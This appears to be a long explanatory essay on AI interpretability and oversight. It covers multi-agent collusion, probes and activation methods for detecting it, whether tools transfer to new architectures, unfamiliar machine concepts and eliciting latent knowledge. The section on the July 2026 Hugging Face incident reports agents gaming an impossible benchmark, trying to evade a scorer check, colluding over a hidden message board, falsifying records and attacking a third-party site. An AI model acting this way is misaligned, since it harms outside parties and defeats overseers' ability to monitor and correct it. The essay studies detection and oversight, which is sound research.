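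OpenAI concludes from its results that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on written reasoning. Reading activations is an obvious candidate. In the audits of Claude, Anthropic's lens showed words such as "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. To also cover memory, developers would have to read activations while the agent works, with its notes in the context window, because they can't know before deployment what the notes will contain. Most of the memory studies measured only behaviour, so it is unclear whether a probe trained on short prompts still works when the context includes 20,000 tokens of notes.

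## Can inspecting each model predict what a group of agents will do?

An agent's behaviour can change as much from reading other agents' messages as from reading its own old notes. A group's behaviour therefore depends on at least three things: how each agent tends to respond in a given situation, how those tendencies vary across the group, and which agents can communicate with each other. A single model's weights contain at most the first. The same 1,000 agents may behave very differently with a shared message board than without one, although inspecting their weights would give the same result both times.

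Someone who knew exactly how every agent would respond to every message could in principle predict the group's behavior by simulating it. But inspecting a model gives only approximate knowledge of how it will respond, and a small mistake about one agent can sometimes lead to a large mistake about the group.

### One different agent in a hundred

The classic illustration from sociology is Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which studies choices with two options, such as whether to join a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

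Suppose 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where an agent's threshold is the number of others that must join before it does. The agent with threshold 0 joins first, then the agent with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the agent with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first agent would join, because every other agent would be waiting for at least two others.

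More generally, let F(k) be the number of agents with a threshold of k or less. The group keeps growing as long as F(k) is greater than k and stops at the first k where F(k) = k. The first group stops at 100, and the second stops at 1 because F(1) = 1.

An inspector examining the agents one at a time would find 99 of them identical across the two groups. The groups' average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. A probe that estimates thresholds only to within one or two could not distinguish the groups. Granovetter concluded that counting people's preferences alone can't determine the outcome.

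The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make a group less sensitive to such small differences, and so more predictable. Suppose that in each round, every agent that hasn't joined has a 1% chance of joining at random. In the second group, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 99 does so in the first round, and then everyone else follows. After a few rounds, both groups almost always end up with all 100 members taking part. This makes the outcome easier to predict, but it is bad if the action is harmful.

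### The Hugging Face incident

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

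Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of flaws in the benchmark. While looking for ways to cheat, some of them found a channel for leaving messages for other agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, which was running with reduced safeguards.

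The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected it to check how they had obtained their answers and spent days trying to evade that check, which METR believes did not exist.

Several agents deliberately risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, which would have been pointless for an agent working alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

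The group also developed conventions. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the message board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, and the practice spread. METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes over the whole period.

Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours of one agent finding a way in. The curve would look much the same whether agents joined because others had, as in Granovetter's cascade, or all reacted to the same news. METR had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help the others (an agent could have several reasons). METR didn't have time to check these classifications in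 detail, but if they are right, most of the agents had a reason to join that didn't depend on what the others did. They would not have had the opportunity without the group, though.

The group also sometimes restrained its members. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped the plan. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

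The incident is probably not isolated. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) mentions a case from September in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation.

### What investigators could reconstruct

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their source and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

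This let them establish who wrote almost any message, when the main projects began and what reasons the agents gave. They couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified part of the record, though all the cases they found were small tests.

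METR doesn't list activations among its main sources, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model that was mainly responsible, so METR could not query it. In such cases, someone with the weights could still run the transcripts through the model again, recompute the activations, and look for signs of what the agents had left unsaid.

The volume of text was a bigger obstacle, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 32 years of full-time work to finish them all. So the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

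The AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one analysis didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Sol was also the model for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR didn't notice the analysts lying but couldn't rule it out. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, said afterwards that the field lacks good ways to understand or oversee many AIs working together, according to Mother Jones.

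Preventing the incident might not have required understanding the group. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off for the tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Checking each agent's actions works when the individual steps are visibly harmful, but much less well when a group divides a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent.

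### Reading several models at once

Agents can also collude without leaving any trace in what they write. In 2026, researchers began to look for such collusion by comparing the internals of several agents. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) put four agents on a committee choosing between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained a probe to tell colluding agents from honest ones, used it to score each agent, and combined the four scores.

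A group's score depends on how the agents' individual scores are combined. Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1. One method takes the highest score, 2.0. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, giving 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. If the topic under discussion makes every agent look suspicious, the scores might be 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8. The first method would still give 2.0 and raise the same alarm, while the second would give only 0.1. But the second would miss a group in which everyone colludes. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best across all models and tasks.

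The best methods detected collusion almost perfectly in new committee scenarios and in a card game where one agent signalled to another through innocent-sounding table talk. An AI monitor that read only the text of the card games caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committee scenarios. But on other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups when set to flag only 1% of honest ones. A company that checked 1,000 groups, ten of which were colluding, would catch about four of them and raise about ten false alarms.

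The method of Molinari and Bettineschi needs no examples of collusion to learn from. It uses the Jacobian lens, the Anthropic method that lists words a model is disposed to say, and it works roughly as follows:

1. For each agent, work out what share of its J-space activity each word accounts for.
2. For each pair of agents and each word, multiply the two shares and take the square root. This measures how strongly the pair shares the word.
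3. Subtract the average of the same measure for pairings between a member of the pair and an outsider, and count negative results as zero.
4. Average the results over words, layers and turns. The score of the most suspicious pair becomes the score of the group.

Suppose the word "conceal" accounts for 9% of agent A's activity, 4% of B's, 1% of C's and none of D's. The measure for A and B is √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. The four pairings of A or B with C or D give 0.03, 0.02, 0 and 0, which average 0.0125. Subtracting that average from 0.06 leaves 0.0475 as evidence that A and B share something the others don't.

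The table compares this method with probes trained on labelled examples of collusion. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four open-weight models.

| Task | Probes trained on labelled examples | Pair comparison without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Card game with hidden signals | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Tasks in which agents have different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

The pair comparison assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. When agents have different jobs, honest pairs also share concepts that the other agents lack, and the method does no better than chance. This is a serious limitation because people often use several agents to divide up work. The test with different roles also used only one observation of each agent, and the method improves with more observations.

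The colluding agents had instructions to collude, so both methods may be detecting the instructions rather than the collusion itself, which is the problem Kumar found with deception probes. Agents can also collude without instructions. Rose and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which language models that set prices settled on higher prices than competition would produce, without being told to collude. They also cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which simple forms of hidden communication emerged from badly chosen training incentives.

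Rose and colleagues tested their probes on a case of this kind. Pairs of agents had to review each other's work, but a bug stopped them from sending enough information to do it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by approving work it couldn't verify. An AI judge found signs of collusion in the agents' written reasoning in only two of those rounds. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues caution that some agents may have shown poor judgement instead, in which case there was no collusion to find.

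### Do copies make a group easier to study?

Optimists have a good reply to some of this, since about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one model. Pope had argued that an expensive process for controlling an AI is worth the money because it works on every copy. The same goes for inspecting a model, whereas closely studying one person in a crowd of 1,200 wouldn't tell us about the others.

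The incident partly supports this. Almost all the agents in the busiest hour gave the same reason for joining. New arrivals often understood very terse messages immediately, which METR thinks may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Tests of a single copy could have revealed two dispositions that mattered a great deal, a willingness to cheat on impossible tasks and an eagerness to help other agents, but the tests would have had to include other agents, or at least messages that appeared to come from them.

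A developer could estimate thresholds by showing one copy of the model a made-up message board on which 0, 10 or 100 agents have already joined some project, and recording how often the copy joins too. Repeating the test with different tasks and instructions would give an estimate of F(k), and so of where the group would settle. But the model might recognise the board as fake. The developer would also have to guess what the project would be, and in July the agents came up with their own projects.

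Identical dispositions can make a group less stable as well as easier to study. For example, if all 100 agents have a threshold of 1, none of them joins, but if one joins by accident, the other 99 do too.

Copying can also turn a model's slight preference into a nearly certain group choice. Suppose 1,200 copies must choose between two conventions, and each copy prefers the first 55% of the time. If the group adopts the majority's preference, it will choose the first convention more than 99.9% of the time. If everyone follows whichever agent speaks first, it will do so only 55% of the time. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the rule for reaching agreement differs. An inspector who tested one copy 100 times could easily miss the preference, because a copy with no preference would choose the first convention at least 55 times in about 18% of such 100-test runs. The preference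 would be obvious after 10,000 tests, and tests on copies take little compute.

Copies of a model also start to behave differently once they have different tasks, messages and roles. For example, the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments had the same weights as most of the agents that carried them out.

Comparing internals works best on copies of the same model, because their activations are directly comparable. Even among copies, the number of possible groups quickly becomes too large to check them all. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, while 1,200 agents can form more than 10³⁶¹. Checking only the 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents would be feasible, but the pair comparison looks for concepts that two agents share and the rest don't. In July, over 90% of the agents on the board took part in the attack, so there might have been little contrast to detect unless the developer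 also recorded agents that never found the board. In a group built from several companies' models, the activations wouldn't be directly comparable, and no single developer would hold all the weights.

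## Do the tools carry over to new architectures?

The same tools usually work on different companies' models because nearly all of today's language models are based on one design, the transformer. Developers keep changing that design, mostly to make models cheaper or more capable, and a change could accidentally stop a tool from working.

### What each lever needs

Shaping needs gradients, so a small change in a weight has to cause a small change in the loss that backpropagation can compute. This fails when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model picks one word at a time, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the pick the same but occasionally switches it to a different word. Developers can instead get a noisy estimate of the gradient through reinforcement learning, where they have the model try a task many times, score the attempts and push the weights towards the better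 ones.

Most tools for reading and editing a model's internals need more than gradients. They assume a fixed stack of layers, so a probe trained on layer 20 always reads the same stage of the computation. They assume that every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers, so a direction added at one layer reaches all the later ones. They also assume that each position in the text holds one word, which the model processes once.

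This difference explains how Sotala and Belrose could both be right, though their remarks about architecture seem to conflict. Sotala was talking about reading models when he hoped for a good toolkit within a decade, provided that developers did not keep switching to "entirely different mechanisms". Belrose was talking about "white-box optimization", which shapes models, when she denied that her argument depended on AI resembling a language model. If a new architecture had usable gradients but no probe worked on it, her argument would still apply, but his hope would not be met.

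In his replies, Byrnes worried that someone would conclude that language models are fairly safe and then make one more powerful by adding open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world. He wanted that person to re-examine every belief about safety as soon as any part of the architecture or training changed.

### Models with a running memory

A transformer uses all the earlier words each time it processes a new one, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it with each word. Most tools are applied to the shared channel, and this memory is outside it.

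In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three kinds of tool on recurrent models. They compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering with the usual difference of average activations changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and had little effect on flattery or refusal. Adding a steering vector to the recurrent model's memory also worked. Steering both the activations and the memory was only slightly better than steering one, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the memory.

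To test tools for reading a model's internals, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and a transformer to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions without Bob and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard questions with him. Probes built with six different methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.52 and 0.75 on the transformer. A detector of unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer. The researchers did not test tools that trace how a network computes an answer step by step, which seem the most likely to break when the mechanism changes.

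Recurrent layers have since entered widely used models. According to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, 48 of the 64 layers in the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B keep a running memory. When Digisensus ran some layers several times per word, each run also updated the memory, so its engineers had to save the memory beforehand and restore it before every extra run. An interpretability researcher who reruns layers to test an edit would need to do the same.

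### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x) + …

where E₁(x) is the first expert's output and g₁ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts it doesn't choose. The choice itself is a jump, but the weights of the chosen experts vary smoothly, so the gradient still reaches the router and ordinary training works.

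Probing a mixture-of-experts model requires an adjustment, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) therefore trained each probe only on tokens that its expert had received. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code, using probes limited to between 1 and 64 neurons. A neuron that can detect a concept by itself probably has a fairly clear meaning. In mixtures, one neuron was often nearly enough, while ordinary models usually needed several. A mixture with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token, did better than an ordinary model from the same family with all 7 billion active. Models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token had the clearest neurons.

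Zimmermann and colleagues found that making image models bigger did not make their units easier to label, but these results suggest that changing the architecture can. However, the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models, because the router has already sorted the tokens before they reach the probe. The researchers also reported the best expert in any layer, which gave a mixture many more candidates than an ordinary model.

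Herbst and colleagues also had a language model label hundreds of whole experts and test the labels on new texts, much as O'Neill and colleagues did with autoencoder components. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and another responded to the administrative geography of Iran. Labelling experts takes far less work than labelling the millions of components in a large autoencoder. But an expert contains many neurons, and Herbst and colleagues warn that a short label can leave out important context and advise against treating interpretability alone as a guarantee of safety.

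Editing can be quite precise in these models. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), an intervention in the late layers aimed at Bengali cut its language consistency score from 97.6 to 24.8, while scores for the seven other languages moved by 3.2 points or less. The same intervention in early or middle layers barely affected Bengali, so the choice of layer matters here too. However, the experiment disabled an ability, which is probably easier than adding one.

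### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and predict all the missing words at once, rather than writing from left to right. They keep some predictions, blank out the rest and repeat. The model processes each position many times, and a position may hold a blank at one step and a word at the next.

Researchers who train an autoencoder on a diffusion language model must choose which positions it learns from, and those who steer the model must choose when to intervene. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of autoencoders on blank positions and another on filled ones, for two diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then added a steering direction at each of 30 steps.

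In some early layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the model's loss. Wang and colleagues present this as a favourable sign, and it suggests that the reconstruction kept what the model needed. But a perfect copy would leave the loss unchanged, so the autoencoder must have altered the computation. An inspector wants to know what the unmodified model does.

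The steering score adds the gain in the target concept to 0.3 times the change in fluency. Steering scored higher on the diffusion model Dream-7B than on the comparable Qwen model at five of the six layers tested. At layer 23, Dream scored 0.24 and Qwen scored 0.15. The researchers used the same range of strengths for both models, but they steered Dream 30 times at every position, so the total amount of steering was not the same.

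### Reasoning in loops

A model can also reason without writing words. In one approach, the model produces activations at each step and feeds them back in as if they were the next word. In another, called a looped transformer, the same layers run several times on each token. With either approach, there may be no written reasoning to read, and the activations at "layer 20" may differ from one pass to the next.

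Loops affect shaping differently. A model that never picks a word in the middle of its reasoning has no jumps there, so backpropagation can run through the hidden steps and give an exact gradient. Hidden reasoning can therefore make training more precise, but it also removes the text that people check. Long loops can also make the gradient too small or too large to be much use for training. Suppose a toy loop multiplies the number 1 by the same weight, w, on each of 100 passes. The output is w¹⁰⁰ and the gradient is 100 × w⁹⁹, which is about 0.003 if w is 0.9 and about 1.25 million if w is 1.1. With two passes, the gradient is 1.8 or 2.2.

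Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*) tried to read the hidden steps of small models that feed their activations back in. One arithmetic question asked how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they applied the logit lens, the most likely words at successive hidden steps included the intermediate results, 30 and 40, and the total, 70. Across four models, they found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the questions the models got right, if they also counted numbers that appeared in the question. They found solutions to unrelated problems 2% to 8% of the time.

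They also used a method that didn't need the solution in advance. They guessed which sum each hidden step was doing, then changed a number in the question to see whether the step changed to match. If the question says six crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 60. For the best model, this produced a verified chain of reasoning for 67% of its correct answers when all three checks had to succeed, and for 93% when one was enough. Verified chains were much rarer for wrong answers, where an overseer would most want one.

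The results are encouraging but depend on how the researchers trained the models. They used written solutions, which tends to make the hidden steps resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say the approach may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning during pretraining, where training does less to make that reasoning resemble language. Under one of the two training methods, increasing model size from 124 million to about a billion parameters cut the share of verified chains by up to 49 percentage points. Under the other, the share changed by at most 8 points.

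Belrose had argued that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short whenever they want, or force it to explain itself in human language. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short, the models almost always gave the same answers on logic puzzles even with no hidden steps, so there was little hidden reasoning to worry about. Forcing an explanation is a weaker safeguard, because the explanation may not match the hidden steps.

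Looped transformers have been harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and found little evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning. What they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Extra loops barely improved Huginn's answers, so it may not have been doing much hidden reasoning. The results in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) are more encouraging. Activations often settle into a cycle, in which each block of layers ends up near the same values on every pass, and each pass frequently resembles the computation of an ordinary model. A probe trained on one settled pass should therefore work on the next. But the model makes little further progress on a problem once its activations settle, so a monitor would need to read the earlier passes,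 where they are still changing.

### What frontier models use

Developers disclose little about their most capable models, but Herbst and colleagues describe mixtures of experts as the dominant choice for scaling language models. Some open-weight models depart from the standard transformer in several ways. Digisensus, for example, describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a mixture of experts with 125 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active per token, in which most layers also keep a running memory.

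Looped transformers have reached large models too. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.4 from an existing model with 750 billion parameters and runs a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai said that looped models trained from scratch had performed worse than ordinary ones for the same amount of compute. No independent tests were available when the article appeared.

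The evidence that GPT-6 Astra uses loops is mostly second-hand. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the alarm about them to a report by The Information. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. A week later, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still called the architectural details rumours.

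Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of layers the model can run in sequence before it has to write something. Repeated layers count each time they run, so a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times has a depth of eight. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out, a model with a depth of 100 has to write at least nine notes along the way, and one with a depth of 200 at least four. On this account, looping Astra's layers is no worse for oversight than building a model with more layers, provided the depth stays modest. OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

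Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why developers don't make models loop without limit. Extra loops use computing power that could go toward more written reasoning, and models learn to reason partly by imitating human text, which contains no examples of hidden loops. Better training methods could remove the second obstacle.

### How long the tools lag

| Design | Early model | Study of whether tools work | Gap |
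|---|---|---|---|
| Running memory | Mamba, December 2023 | Paulo and colleagues, April 2024 | 4 months |
| Looped layers | Huginn, February 2025 | Lu and colleagues, July 2025 | 5 months |
| Blank-filling | LLaDA, early 2025 | Wang and colleagues, February 2026 | About a year |
| Hidden reasoning steps | Coconut, December 2024 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe, April 2026 | 16 months |

The last gap shrinks to a year if we count a December 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite. Work on looped models is also speeding up. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), which studies a looped model, cites four other such studies published between April and July 2026.

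These gaps are short partly because the new designs keep some features of older ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that one of their tools requires only that each layer add its output to a running total, as layers do in both transformers and modern recurrent models. Mixtures of experts, diffusion models and looped transformers generally keep this feature too. A design without it would be a much harder test of Sotala's condition.

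The table also measures how long researchers took to try basic tools on small models, which falls far short of auditing a frontier model. Huginn has less than 1/200 as many parameters as the model Z.ai built GLM-5.4 from. Herbst and colleagues lacked the computing power to include the largest mixture-of-experts models, although they expect their findings to hold for them. A developer can start work on its own design months before release, so its private tools may lag less than the public ones.

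## Can people read concepts that humans do not have?

A tool can work on a new model design and still produce results that nobody understands. People choose in advance what a probe detects, and they label features with words they already use. If a model relies on concepts that humans lack, these tools may show only the nearest human concept, or nothing.

### Three degrees of unfamiliarity

Some of a model's concepts may be new combinations of familiar ones. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, found a plan to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king and sacrifice its own queen a few moves later. Strong players know both ideas, but a grandmaster who studied the position missed the plan.

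Other concepts may be unfamiliar but learnable. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model a made-up word and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, until including it in a request made the model answer in one sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack". The paper calls this a machine-only synonym, a word that affects the model in a way people find unintuitive. People would not guess that "lack" means "answer in one sentence" to this model, but they can easily learn it.

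There is no confirmed example of a concept that humans cannot understand. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests two candidates. One is the general concept behind move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and according to the paper, people do not yet understand that concept. The other is adversarial examples, such as a meaningless word in a prompt that drastically changes a model's response. But people may still come to understand the concept behind move 37, and adversarial examples could be defects in a model rather than concepts.

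### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the researchers used both:

1. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
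2. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected.
3. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, using as few activations as possible.
4. They searched for other positions where the same direction separated good play from worse play. These became puzzles that illustrate the concept.

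Suppose a toy network has two activations. They are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in the rejected line. The first activation alone separates the lines at both steps (2 against 1, then 3 against 1), so the direction (1, 0) is a candidate concept even if nobody knows what it means.

The researchers then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of its puzzles and tested it on the rest. The student had to be a version that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, and this requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty test kept only directions that could be rebuilt better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.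 About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
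| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but an average gain that large with eight rises and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

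It's harder to say what caused the improvement, because the study had no control group and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think players at this level do so anyway. The study counted a puzzle as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and it didn't measure whether anyone won more games.

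The plan with the queen sacrifice shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. Because the pawn had moved, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster also described part of AlphaZero's plan in another of this concept's puzzles as "not natural", and Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that break the usual principles. Much of what they found may therefore be unfamiliar combinations rather than wholly new concepts.

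The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn, because the filter kept only those that another network could learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure human failure to learn either, because it reflects the choice of student. The people who did learn were four of the best players alive. An AI company would need reviewers with comparable skill in every field where its model outperformed people.

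### Would a label reveal an unfamiliar concept?

Schut and colleagues taught concepts with examples instead of words. Most such work on language models relies on labels that other language models write and score. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites researchers who treat these labels only as hypotheses.

A label can score well and still miss an unfamiliar concept. Suppose a feature responds to 100 passages, of which 85 contain threats and the other 15 share some property that people have no word for. The label "threats" covers most cases, so a reviewer would probably accept it. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017, which tracked positive and negative sentiment fairly well. They would give it a new name to remind people that the network's concept of sentiment probably differs from the human one.

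Explanations of unfamiliar features are also hard to check because nobody has verified answers to compare them with. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the process is circular when language models both write and grade the labels. Its software compares explanations from several models and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, but models that learned from similar human text could easily agree on the same inadequate word. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), people reviewed 100 explanations that an AI judge had scored zero. Only 27% were real mistakes by the model that wrote them, and 43.5% scored zero because the judge had used poor automatic labels as the correct answer. An accurate description of an unfamiliar feature could be marked wrong for the same reason.

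Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words could probably describe any concept, at some length, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use, as if people had to define a house each time they mentioned one. New words are shorter, and people can combine them with other words. New words don't help with a concept that people couldn't follow even with a full description. They also don't help the Jacobian lens, which lists only existing words, though an activation verbalizer can write longer descriptions.

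Prediction is a better test of understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person who has studied a machine concept can tell where it applies in new examples. The person doesn't need a name for the concept, and the test is close to what the grandmasters did. But it only works for concepts that someone has already isolated.

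To find a concept that everyone missed, researchers would have to look for what they can't yet explain in a model. A feature might have no label that predicts it well, or several labelling models might disagree about it. Part of a layer's activity might remain unexplained, as it did with GPT-4. The most promising method may be that of Schut and colleagues, who compared cases where a stronger and a weaker version of a system chose differently, then looked for what explained the difference. All of these signs can have other causes, such as noise or a badly trained autoencoder. The comparison method is also easier to use in chess, because AlphaZero's search shows which lines it prefers and game results show that its preferences are good.

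Progress outside chess has been slower. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) reports that there is no validated way yet to turn what models of tables, time series or genes have captured into explicit knowledge that people can rely on. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing informative examples. The participants trained on electrical circuits and then tried to apply the strategy in two related domains.

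### Asking about the diamond

Overseers may not need to understand an unfamiliar concept if the model can truthfully answer questions about familiar things. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault to explain why getting truthful answers is difficult.

The AI controls the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to operate. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video they would like. Some sequences could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the video. People need only a true answer to the question "Is the diamond still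 there?", even if they don't understand how the trick works.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. Developers could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

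- A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

In the simple cases both reporters give the right answer, so they have the same loss. Suppose a sophisticated plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If human labellers get 10 of 1,000 training examples wrong, a perfect translator disagrees with the labels 10 times and a perfect simulator never does, so training favours the simulator.

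Christiano and colleagues think training might most naturally produce a translator rather than the simulator, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on, but they want a method that would work even in the worst case. They also recommend more cameras and sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on people always having enough of them to catch an AI that searches for plans that look good.

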